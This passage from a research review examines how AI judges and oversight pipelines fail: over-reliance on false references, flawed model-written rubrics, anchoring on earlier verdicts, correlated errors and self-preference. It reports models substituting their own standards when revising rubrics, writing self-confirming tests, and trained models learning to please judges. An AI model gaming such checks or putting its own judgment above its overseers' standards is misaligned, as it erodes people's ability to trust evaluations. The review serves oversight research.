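These figures probably exaggerate the judge's inconsistency. In most of the other cases, it marked both the original criterion and its reverse as "not met". That can be correct, because a response that never mentions a drug neither recommends it nor advises against it. The judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment is a reason to test the wording of any rubric, but it provides little evidence about requirements that models invent, because physicians wrote the criteria.

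### Is this a commission error?

Model judges mostly don't enforce requirements that another model invented, because in most of these experiments they received instructions rather than advice. Zhang and colleagues required their judges to decide by the checklist alone, and Asgari and colleagues had theirs answer yes/no questions, then used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a verdict. If a report doesn't recommend closing public access, a judge that answers "no" when asked whether it does is correct, even though the evaluation then rejects a good report.

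Asgari and colleagues gave the judges a little more freedom by joining the checks into a paragraph and asking for a single verdict. On RAGTruth, this raised the share of good responses that passed from 41.2% to 75.0%, close to the 80.6% without a rubric. But on the security reports, judges using the model-written requirements still failed nearly every correct report. A missing recommendation leaves less room for judgment than an inference that may go too far. Even the paragraph version told the judge to fail any report that did not meet the standard, so the judges were still mostly following instructions.

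To test for commission errors, researchers could tell the judge that recommendations are optional and present the checklist as another model's suggestions. If the judge passed a report when grading without the checklist, but failed the same report for lacking a recommendation when given the checklist, it would be relying too much on the checklist.

People also do badly with generated rubrics. Zhang and colleagues asked two experienced annotators to judge 100 of their pairs. The annotators were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. A Gemini judge's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 83% to 54%. Neither was tested without a rubric on these pairs, so we can't tell whether the generated rubrics did harm or only failed to help. But the similar drops suggest that the main problem was the rubrics, not a special tendency of models to defer to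 them.

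## When do model judges disregard the reference or rubric they are given?

Model judges disregard a reference answer most often when it contradicts something they have learned well, especially if the reference is absurd. When the reference is the judge's own earlier answer, the judge tends to follow it even if it is wrong. Judges also misapply sound rubrics by accepting incomplete evidence or adding requirements of their own.

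### References that contradict the judge's knowledge

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on roughly 3,450 questions about general knowledge, science and current events. Each question had two references, the original and a false replacement, and two answers to grade, one matching each reference. Each judge graded both answers against both references. Judges had to decide whether an answer agreed with the reference, so when the reference was false, they should have accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

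The researchers took some replacements at random from other questions with the same type of answer. For example, the actor Bing Russell replaced Shere Khan as the answer to a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Other replacements were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5, and the researchers kept only those that all 13 judges considered wrong.

The table shows how often six of the judges gave the verdict their instructions called for on 1,000 general-knowledge questions with random replacements.

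| Judge | Original reference, both answers | False reference, false answer | False reference, true answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 26.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.3% | 50.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 54.3% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.5% | 50.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.1% | 96.2% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 92.6% |

GPT-4o's accuracy over both answers fell by 37 points, compared with 13 points on the same questions when the replacements were plausible. Lee and colleagues describe the losses as substantial for all the judges, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set of questions. Larger judges did not always lose less, since Qwen2.5-32B lost more than Qwen2.5-7B on these questions.

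The loss seems to come from the conflict between the false reference and the judge's knowledge. It almost disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer, so the judges were able to follow the procedure. The loss was also larger when the false reference named a famous person and smaller for facts that change quickly. Judges may disregard a reference more when they are more confident of the facts, which would explain both results, but the study did not measure their confidence.

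With a false reference, GPT-4o accepted the false answer on 26.8% of questions and the true answer on 8.3%, so it accepted neither on at least 64.9%. It mostly required an answer both to match the reference and to be true, rather than grading from memory alone.

A false reference could therefore still make GPT-4o reject a true answer. Its own answers had agreed with the original reference on 673 of the 1,000 questions. It rejected the true answer on at least 590 of these (88%), even if every true answer it accepted was among them. GPT-4o was following its instructions here, but this rate would be alarming if it had been free to decide what was true.

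### When disobedience would be a virtue

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as a failure because a judge in this kind of test is supposed to apply the reference it is given. Facts change after a model is trained, so a judge whose training data names last year's racing champion should accept an answer that names this year's. Some tests also deliberately use reference answers that are false in the real world.

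The same behaviour would help if someone had entered the wrong reference by mistake. The judge would correctly reject "Bing Russell", much as hotline workers in Pennsylvania overrode some faulty risk scores. But the judge often cannot tell from the prompt whether a strange reference is a mistake, an update or a deliberate fiction.

Whether a judge should follow its reference depends on which of them is usually right when they disagree. Suppose that 2% of references are wrong, the judge is wrong about 10% of questions, and these errors are independent. Only the reference is right on 9.8% of questions (0.98 × 0.10), and only the judge is right on 1.8% (0.02 × 0.90). The reference is right in 84% of these conflicts, so the judge should follow it. If the judge were wrong about only 1% of questions, it would be right in about two thirds of the conflicts.

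Because the judges received the references as instructions and not as advice, the experiment tests obedience rather than automation bias.

### References the judge writes itself

A judge that uses its own answer as the reference rarely disagrees with that reference. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges answer each question first, then put that answer in the grading prompt as a "reference answer". In the ordinary condition, the judges also had to solve the problem before grading, but they could already see the answer they were grading.

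The method helped when the judge's own answer was right. On wrong answers to MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the judges' scores rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its grading got worse, because it could penalise a correct answer for not matching its own. Overall, the method beat ordinary grading on MMLU Pro for judges that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other tests.

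They also measured the correlation between the judge's success at answering a question and its success at grading, after adjusting for whether the graded answer was correct. This correlation rose by about 0.35 on average, and from 0.28 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro.

The losses look like over-reliance. The prompt still told the judge to solve the problem independently and compare its result with the reference, so it was free to reject the reference, and it graded these questions better without one. But a judge that solves the same problem twice will often repeat its mistake, so its second attempt is a weak check on the first.

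One likely reason for the gains is that the judge produces its own answer before another answer can influence it. In ordinary grading on MMLU Pro, the share of answers the judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points too high.

Judges can also make too little use of a good reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 judges pick the better of two responses on five human-labelled datasets. With an existing prompt, the judges' average accuracy was 72.3% without a reference, 73.3% with one they had written themselves and 74.0% with one by GPT-4o, a stronger model. A new prompt that explained how to use GPT-4o's reference raised accuracy to 79.1%. The researchers' own prompt without a reference reached 73.7%.

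That prompt described the reference as factually correct and discouraged content that went beyond it. Shi and colleagues did not test deliberately false references, so their results do not show how much harm the same guidance would do with a wrong reference.

### A correct reference that made a judge worse

A reference can mislead a judge even when everything in it is true. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in machine-written news summaries. They varied whether the judge also saw the original article, a correct human-written summary, or both. The test covered 320 sentences with errors and 312 without. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

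| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Adding the reference summary removed about three quarters of the improvement from the article. Kumar and colleagues ran the reference conditions three times and got nearly the same result each time.

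The researchers' explanation is that a reference summary is only one of many good summaries. The judge may flag a correct sentence as unsupported because the reference leaves out the fact it reports, even though the article confirms it. The reference may also have had so much influence because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article, but the researchers did not test this.

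Over-reliance describes the result better than redundancy does, because the judge had the article and performed much better when it used the article alone. Redundancy cannot explain why false alarms more than doubled, since a reference that merely repeated information from the article should have left the judge's accuracy about the same. The case is unusual because the reference was not wrong. The judge mistakenly treated a fact's absence from the reference as evidence against the fact. Mammogram readers who trust a blank film make a similar inference, but they miss cancers instead of raising false alarms.

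Extra text could also have made the judge flag more sentences for other reasons. Kumar and colleagues do not report whether the new false alarms fell mainly on facts that the reference summary left out, which would help check this. Another limitation is that a small language model, not a person, matched the judge's complaints to the sentences.

The effect reversed when each question had a single correct answer. On 500 pairs of true and false answers, the judge scored 0.645 with only the question, 0.852 with supporting text and 0.919 with the reference answer alone. Adding the reference to the supporting text raised the judge's score by 0.051. Part of the benefit from the reference is automatic, because a correct answer to such a question usually repeats it.

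The judge may also mark down answers that differ from the one it would give. Without supporting text or a reference, it wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question, perhaps because the question prompted it to come up with its own answer. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Feedback from a judge that cannot see the requirements

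A judge may lack the standard it should apply. Kumar and colleagues studied responses from two language models to requests with checkable requirements, such as a particular length or format. The judge received only the response and listed its faults. The model that wrote the response then revised it, and a program counted how many requirements it met.

In a test with 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round of feedback, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. When the models were told only to revise, the share rose to 89.9% after three rounds.

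In a larger test with 1,080 responses, one round of feedback led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that they had already met. Without feedback, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 were side effects of changes elsewhere.

The revising models could still see the original request, so they could have checked these complaints against it and rejected them. The 185 cases therefore look like commission errors by those models. The judge, by contrast, made its mistakes because it could not see the requirements.

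Hiding the whole request is an extreme case. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the request without its requirements, such as those on format and length, and one round of feedback lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. This version was not run for more rounds, so the steady decline was observed only when the whole request was hidden. Feedback from a Gemini judge that saw the full request raised the share by 4.8 points in the first round. Feedback from a judge that saw only the response was also harmful when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini. On factual questions, however, such feedback from Gemini did about as much harm as asking for a revision without any feedback.

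### Errors in applying sound rubrics

Judges can also fail to follow a clear and reasonable rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compared 18 judges with human labels on 2,458 criteria for research reports and coding sessions. The researchers had removed ambiguous criteria, about 6% of the original set.

The best model judges were about as accurate as trained people. The best judge on research reports had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with an average of 94.5% for human annotators. The best judge on coding sessions had 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for the annotators. The annotators were scored against final labels that their own work had helped to determine.

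The researchers inspected the judges' mistakes and found two main patterns. Some judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, while others added conditions that were not in the criterion. The judges added these conditions themselves, whereas in RubricBench the models that wrote the rubrics invented requirements. The researchers do not report how common each pattern was.

In one example, based on a real case, the rubric required a coding assistant not to reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to show a secret key but named the hidden rule that prevented it from doing so. The judge passed the response because it kept the key secret, which was a related requirement but not the one in the rubric.

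The same judge can be strict on one task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 often turned optional conditions into requirements when judging coding sessions, but often accepted partial reasoning in research reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps in coding sessions.

A prompt requiring explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Inattention alone should not make a judge so much worse under a stricter prompt. Kimi may have started rejecting evidence that was good enough.

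Similar mistakes occur outside agent tasks. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on instruction-following criteria that people had written or checked. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easier criteria but only 56.0% on the hard ones; guessing would score 50%. The hard set contains cases on which other judges had disagreed, and two reasoning models supplied the labels. People agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample from both sets, so some of GPT-4o's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

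On a sample of these cases, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it checked one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once. A judge that overlooks a requirement may therefore have lost track of it while applying the rubric, rather than rejected the rubric.

### What decides whether a judge follows an aid?

The conditions below seem to matter most, but the evidence for some of them is much stronger than for others.

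| Condition | Apparent effect | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reference contradicts what the judge knows | The judge rejects answers that match it | Tested by changing only the reference |
| The reference is absurd, not just wrong | The judge departs from it more often | Tested with random and plausible replacements |
| The prompt explains how to use the reference | The judge follows it more closely | Tested, but not with references that are wrong by accident |
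| The judge checks many criteria at once | It misapplies more of them | Tested in two models by Pan and colleagues |
| The reference is the judge's own answer | The judge follows it, right or wrong | Partly tested; no comparison with the same answer under another name |
| The judge is a newer or reasoning model | It obeys a false reference more often | Seen in comparisons between models |
| The aid is easier to check against than the source | The judge favours the aid | Untested explanation |

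Instructions have a limited effect when the conflict is strong. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference reduced its loss on the general-knowledge questions from 37 points to 23. Asking it to reason in writing reduced its losses with plausible replacements, but increased them with random ones on three of the four sets of questions. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had used its own knowledge to contradict the reference.

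Plausibility may also explain why models in other experiments followed false information so readily. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested adopted far fewer false numbers when a reversed sign made the error obvious. A reference with a small, believable mistake may therefore be more likely to mislead a judge than an absurd one. The reference-swapping study does not settle this, because its judges were instructed to follow even the false references.

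## Do errors grow when one AI check is stacked on another?

Errors can grow, but more often an added check removes fewer of them than its accuracy alone would suggest. The second check may rely on the first one's verdict instead of examining the case, and two models may make the same mistakes even when neither has access to the other's output. Some added checks made results worse in separate experiments, where reviewing models overturned correct verdicts and deleted useful items from good rubrics.

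### Where someone could catch a wrong criterion

In layered oversight, one check uses or reviews the output of another. A typical pipeline has four stages: a model writes a rubric, a judge applies it, a second model or a person reviews the verdict, and the scores train the next model. Suppose the rubric wrongly requires security reports to recommend closing public access to a folder, as a model-written rubric in Asgari and colleagues' experiments did. The table shows what it would take to catch this mistake at each stage.

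| Stage | What it would take to catch the wrong criterion |
| --- | --- |
| A model writes the rubric | Someone compares the rubric with the task, or tries it on reports known to be good |
| A judge applies the rubric | The instructions let the judge question a criterion, and the judge does so |
| A second model or a person reviews the verdict | The reviewer sees the task and the report, and asks whether the verdict is fair as well as whether it follows the rubric |
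| The scores train the next model | Someone tests the trained model with a measure that does not use the rubric |

A mistake at the first stage spreads furthest because people reuse rubrics, but correcting it there also fixes every later verdict at once. *PReMISE* (2026), which proposes a way to audit rubrics, notes that one flaw can pass into a whole benchmark, a data filter or a training run.

A reviewer that has the same rubric as the original judge may not catch errors that come from the rubric. Silva and colleagues describe a method in which a reviewing model compares two judgements of the same response, partly by how well each follows the rubric. A judgement that faithfully applied the needless requirement would do well on that criterion. The prompt also lists accuracy as a criterion, so a careful reviewer could still object.

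No published study appears to measure automation bias through all four stages. Such a study would plant a wrong criterion in the rubric, count how often each later stage let it through, and repeat the run with reviewers who could not see the earlier verdicts. Existing experiments test one or two stages at a time, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

### An illustrative calculation

As a hypothetical example, suppose a check misses 20% of faulty answers, and a second check with the same miss rate examines everything the first one cleared. If their mistakes are independent, the two checks together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faulty answers.

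Now suppose the second checker trusts the first and re-examines only 40% of the cleared answers. It catches 80% of the faults among those, or 32% of all the faults that got past the first check. The other 68% remain:

0.2 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.136

The two checks now miss 13.6% of faulty answers, more than three times as many as before. A third check that behaves like the second misses 68% of those.

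| Number of checks | Faults missed if every check is independent and complete | Faults missed if each later check re-examines only 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.2% |

Errors still fall with every check in this example. The danger is in relying on the figures in the middle column when those in the right-hand column are correct. Three checks would then miss more than eleven times as many faults as expected.

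Errors could grow if the first checker became less careful because another check would follow. If its miss rate rose from 20% to 30%, the two checks together would miss 0.3 × 0.68 = 20.4%, slightly more than one careful check. People may relax when they share responsibility, but it is only a guess that models do. The calculation also leaves out good answers that a second check wrongly rejects.

### Models that make the same mistakes

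Two judges can miss the same faults even when neither sees the other's verdict. Suppose again that each misses 20% of faulty answers, but that the second misses 60% of the ones the first missed, because the same faults are hard for both. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of faulty answers, three times the 4% they would miss if their errors were independent. If the second judge also re-examined only 40% of the answers the first had cleared and accepted the rest, they would miss 0.2 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 16.8%. Hiding the first verdict would make the second judge examine every answer, but would not stop it from making the same mistakes as the first.

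There is good evidence that models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. That baseline is somewhat too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and a few answer keys may be mistaken. But a plausible wrong option can still mislead both a model and a second model checking its work.

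The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. So although two strong judges should each make fewer errors than two weak ones, they may have a larger share of their errors in common.

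Adding more judges does not necessarily solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families on language-inference questions. The nine votes together carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and the panel's majority verdict was not meaningfully better than its best member's.

Even judges with quite different designs can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a cheaper program that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

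This matters for a cascade, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a better one. The second judge never receives the first judge's confident errors, and in this study it would have repeated nearly all of them anyway. When the second judge was a fast, low-priced language model, cascades that began with Jev were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, though they often cut costs by more than half.

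Some of Jev's confident errors may not have been errors. Human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 that came from datasets with several raters. When people disagree, two models agreeing with each other against the majority is weaker evidence that the models share a fault.

### Judges that grade their own family

The overlap also affects which models a judge favours. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark other models' answers without a reference answer. Even after adjusting for each model's accuracy, they found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

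A precise rubric does not remove this preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a response avoids commas or whether code passes a particular test. They considered only criteria that a response had failed, and compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own responses and those of unrelated models:

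self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for its own responses / rate for unrelated models' responses

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tests, most of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, which is less extreme than it seems because GPT-5 judged 97% of all the coding criteria correctly and so rarely passed other models' faulty code. On the instruction-following test, 11 judges had ratios above 1, but only two clearly so.

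A model may miss faults in its own code because it favours its own work, or because it misreads the programming problem the same way when judging the code as it did when writing it. Either way, the result is similar for someone building a pipeline, since the judge is weakest on the faults its own model produces.

The effect also varies between judges and tasks. On HealthBench, GPT-5 was about 1.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, whereas Llama 4 Maverick judged its own responses more harshly than others'. HealthBench has no program to check verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. On the instruction-following test, taking the majority verdict of five judges from different families reduced self-preference compared with the individual judges but did not eliminate it.

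### Reviewers that see an earlier verdict

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can separate shared errors from reliance on an earlier verdict. It used 441 samples of company data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. A small Llama model had sorted the samples into three categories and, according to human labels, got 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 then judged those 222 again, with or without the earlier label in its prompt.

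| What GPT-4.1 saw | Corrected the wrong label | Repeated the wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier label | 21.6% | 65.8% |
| The earlier wrong label | 11.3% | 81.5% |

GPT-4.1 repeated about two thirds of the first model's mistakes when it wasn't shown that model's decisions. Showing it the first model's label raised that share by 16 percentage points and roughly halved the corrections. Telling GPT-4.1 only that the sample was a revision had almost no effect, so the label is the most likely cause of the increase, although the prompt with the label also included an attempt number.

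The researchers gave GPT-4.1 false labels for the 219 samples that the first model had got right. Without a label, GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these correctly. When shown the false label, it switched to that label in 17 of those 167, an override rate of 10.2%. In a real pipeline, the earlier labels on these samples would have been correct and might have helped, so the experiment measures the harm from wrong labels, not the overall effect of showing labels.

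In any case, replacing the first verdict with the second would not have improved accuracy. Without labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 samples, compared with 219 for the small Llama model.

Earlier scores can also affect ratings. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note that gave a random failing score for an earlier attempt. The note clearly lowered the average rating in seven of the models, though sometimes only slightly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.7 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The experiment used only failing scores, so it does not show whether a high earlier score would make models too generous.

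Judges that can investigate for themselves can still be swayed by a false claim. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the files another model had produced. The researchers ran each judge three times and took the majority verdict, then ran it three more times with a note stating that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion. When the note was false, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location but still failed the work.

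The 40% figure probably overstates the influence of one model's verdict on another. In a related test that asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to identify types of error, notes from a supposed expert had the largest effect. Notes from an earlier model judge had the smallest effect, though it was still substantial.

The notes also corrected mistakes. Across the five datasets, they overturned 18% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and fixed 30% of its wrong ones. Suppose that Sonnet is right on 80% of cases and that the note's mistakes are independent of Sonnet's. The note then reduces errors only if its probability of being right, p, satisfies:

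p > (0.8 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.71

So a fairly reliable earlier verdict could still be worth showing to the judge. It would need to be more reliable to help a better judge, which has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct verdicts that it could change to wrong ones.

Many of the harmful changes resemble the strong form of automation bias. In 67% of one Claude judge's harmful changes and 75% of the other's, the judge had investigated and stated the right conclusion before reversing it. However, three language models classified these changes, and one of them was the Claude Opus model under test.

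Brown and colleagues found that false reports of failure did more damage than false reports of success on four of the five datasets. Liu and Gao found the reverse for notes about code. The wording of the notes may explain the difference. Liu and Gao's false alarms each named an operation that the model could check, while the notes from Brown and colleagues said only that some requirements were unmet, so a judge has to check every requirement to refute them.

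Further evidence suggests that reviewers can become too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements by model overseers on compliance tasks where the evidence of any fault was always visible. Elaborate records of how the work was done made some overseers reject correct work, but did not make overseers miss errors. Extra material from an earlier stage can therefore increase false rejections.

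In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), nearly every combination of model and prompt did slightly worse after the model reviewed its own first verdict. GPT-4o's average F1 score fell by only 0.01, so the main drawback was the extra call to the model. The tests used older models, and newer ones might review themselves better.

### Models that revise their own rubrics

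An AI can also check the rubric before any judge uses it. Asgari and colleagues asked Claude models to look for gaps and ambiguities in the security rubrics for their 12 made-up systems and revise the rubrics accordingly. They repeated this for four rounds.

The hand-written rubrics initially passed 97% of correct reports. After four rounds of unrestricted revision by Claude Opus 5.5, they passed 6% in one run and 11% in another, about as few as rubrics that a model had written from scratch. The revised rubrics contained 13 requirements to recommend repairs, up from one. The original rubrics caught none of the reports that omitted a real problem their author had not known about. The revised rubrics caught as many as 92% of them, but failed too many correct reports to be of much use.

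A different starting rubric became too lenient. It included a check, learned from human labels, for whether a report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. Opus deleted that check for nearly every system because it seemed vague. The rubric had caught 100% of reports with an unexpected omission, but after the deletion it caught 25% in one run and 8% in another. Claude Sonnet kept the check but rewrote it as a list of expected problems, and the rate again fell to 25%.

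Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Only 2 of these had ever done harm by failing a correct report, and 78 had caught at least one flawed report that no other check in the rubric caught.

Tests written by the same model did not reveal a bad rubric. In a separate attempt to repair an overly strict rubric, the model wrote 72 test reports and said which should pass. A judge using the rubric agreed with at least 71 of these verdicts in every round, but it kept failing 94% of the correct reports in the researchers' own set. The model's "good" test reports included the needless recommendations, so the tests contained the same mistake as the rubric.

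Revision also did damage on human-labelled data. One round of unrestricted revision cut the pass rate of good RAGTruth responses from 71% to 46%, and that of good SummEdits summaries from 78% to 55%. All the revising models were Claude models, so models from other families might make different changes.

In these failures, the revising models replaced a better standard with one of their own. They were not following a faulty aid, so this was not automation bias.

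### When another check helps

An added check is most useful when it has information the first one lacked. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that its sources did not give the cost. A judge given only the answer found no error in three runs, perhaps because the answer looked suitably cautious. When the same judge was also given the sources, it found a price range in one of them and flagged the answer.

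In tests of three judges, access to the source text mattered more than the choice of model. The cheapest judge cost between a tenth and a seventeenth as much as the others. The judges' balanced accuracy at finding errors was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. A second reviewer missing the same information would have added little, and feedback from a judge that cannot see the task's requirements can make answers progressively worse.

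A different model can help too. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written these pieces. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company together found 56.7%.

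The reviews also overlapped less when the models differed. When the same model did both reviews, both found 52% of the errors that either one found. That share was 41% when the original model was paired with a model from another company. The mixed pair still missed more than two fifths of the planted errors.

The benefit may come as much from the second model's ability as from its being different from the first. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside reviewer, did no better than the original model when each worked alone. The records of the same-model reviews lacked the raw outputs, which makes their results harder to verify.

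None of these reviewers saw another's findings. Song also describes an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. This is consistent with the results on visible verdicts, but the pilot is weak evidence for a general rule.

A second layer can also improve a set of verdicts by discarding some of them. In one method that Silva and colleagues survey, several models score each judgement, and the system keeps only those above a threshold. This reportedly raised precision, the share of retained judgements that were correct, by more than 15% on JudgeBench. The gain is most useful when a person can judge the discarded cases or the pipeline can do without them.

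### What reaches the next model

If a rubric rewards a needless recommendation, training on the scores encourages a model to add that recommendation to every report. The consequences would be worse with the database request described earlier, where the rubric favoured a false claim to cover "all cases" over an honest account of the limits. A model trained on such scores could learn to make false claims. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that rubric edits can pass validation and still shift both the judge's preferences and the behaviour of models trained on its labels.

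However, training on another model's labels does not copy every error. Goel and colleagues had small models label examples for 15 language tasks, then trained larger models on those labels. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Larger model after training on those labels | 82.5% |
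| Larger model after training on true labels | 86.3% |

The larger models became more accurate than the smaller models whose labels they were trained on. A larger model trained on the small model's labels correctly answered 72% of the test questions that the small model got wrong but a larger model trained on true labels got right. The larger models also tended to gain more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the small model's. Adjusting for the difference in accuracy weakened this relationship but did not eliminate it.

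A wrong criterion may be harder to overcome than these labelling mistakes. Some of a judge's errors can cancel out during training if they go in different directions on different examples, but a criterion that always rewards the same fault keeps pushing the model the same way. Goel and colleagues did not test this kind of error.

A judge's accuracy is also an imperfect guide to its value in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that more finely graded ratings often improved the trained model without consistently making the judgements more accurate. Finer ratings can separate answers that a coarser scale would score the same, which gives the model more to learn from. Counting the judge's wrong verdicts is therefore not enough to estimate the damage from a bad rubric.

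In the Meta-Rewarding training method, which Silva and colleagues describe, one model answers questions, judges its own answers and then reviews those judgements. The model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, which is evidence that such loops do not always degrade a model. But AlpacaEval 2 also uses a language model as its judge, so part of the improvement could come from learning to write answers that model judges score highly, including answers with faults they fail to detect.

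## What reduces over-reliance in people and in models?

Making people decide before they see an aid's advice can reduce over-reliance, though it has not worked in every setting. Checking the aid's claims in a separate step clearly helped one model and may have helped a second. Warnings and reworded instructions have had smaller or less reliable effects. Other remedies address related problems, such as judges having trouble noticing omissions or rubrics being poor. Most remedies take extra time or money, and some reduce the benefit of good advice.

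### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts someone's automatic acceptance of an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions with 199 people recruited online. From photographs of meals, participants chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI made recommendations, but it missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

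In the first forcing design, participants answered and could then change their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the recommendation and an explanation immediately. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
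| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who used them still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without the AI. Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing and ordinary designs, so forcing probably made people use good advice a little less. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants were right about 67% of the time with forcing designs, compared with 72% with ordinary ones.

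The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment does not show that deciding first was what helped. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested the order directly. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty and were shown wrong assessments from a supposed AI system. The assessments lowered accuracy more when participants saw them before making their own judgement than when they saw them after. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

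Forcing also makes an aid less pleasant to use. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than those without forcing (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who enjoy effortful thinking got the whole replacement right 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. For other people, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance, but both groups became better at choosing the ingredient to remove when forcing was used.

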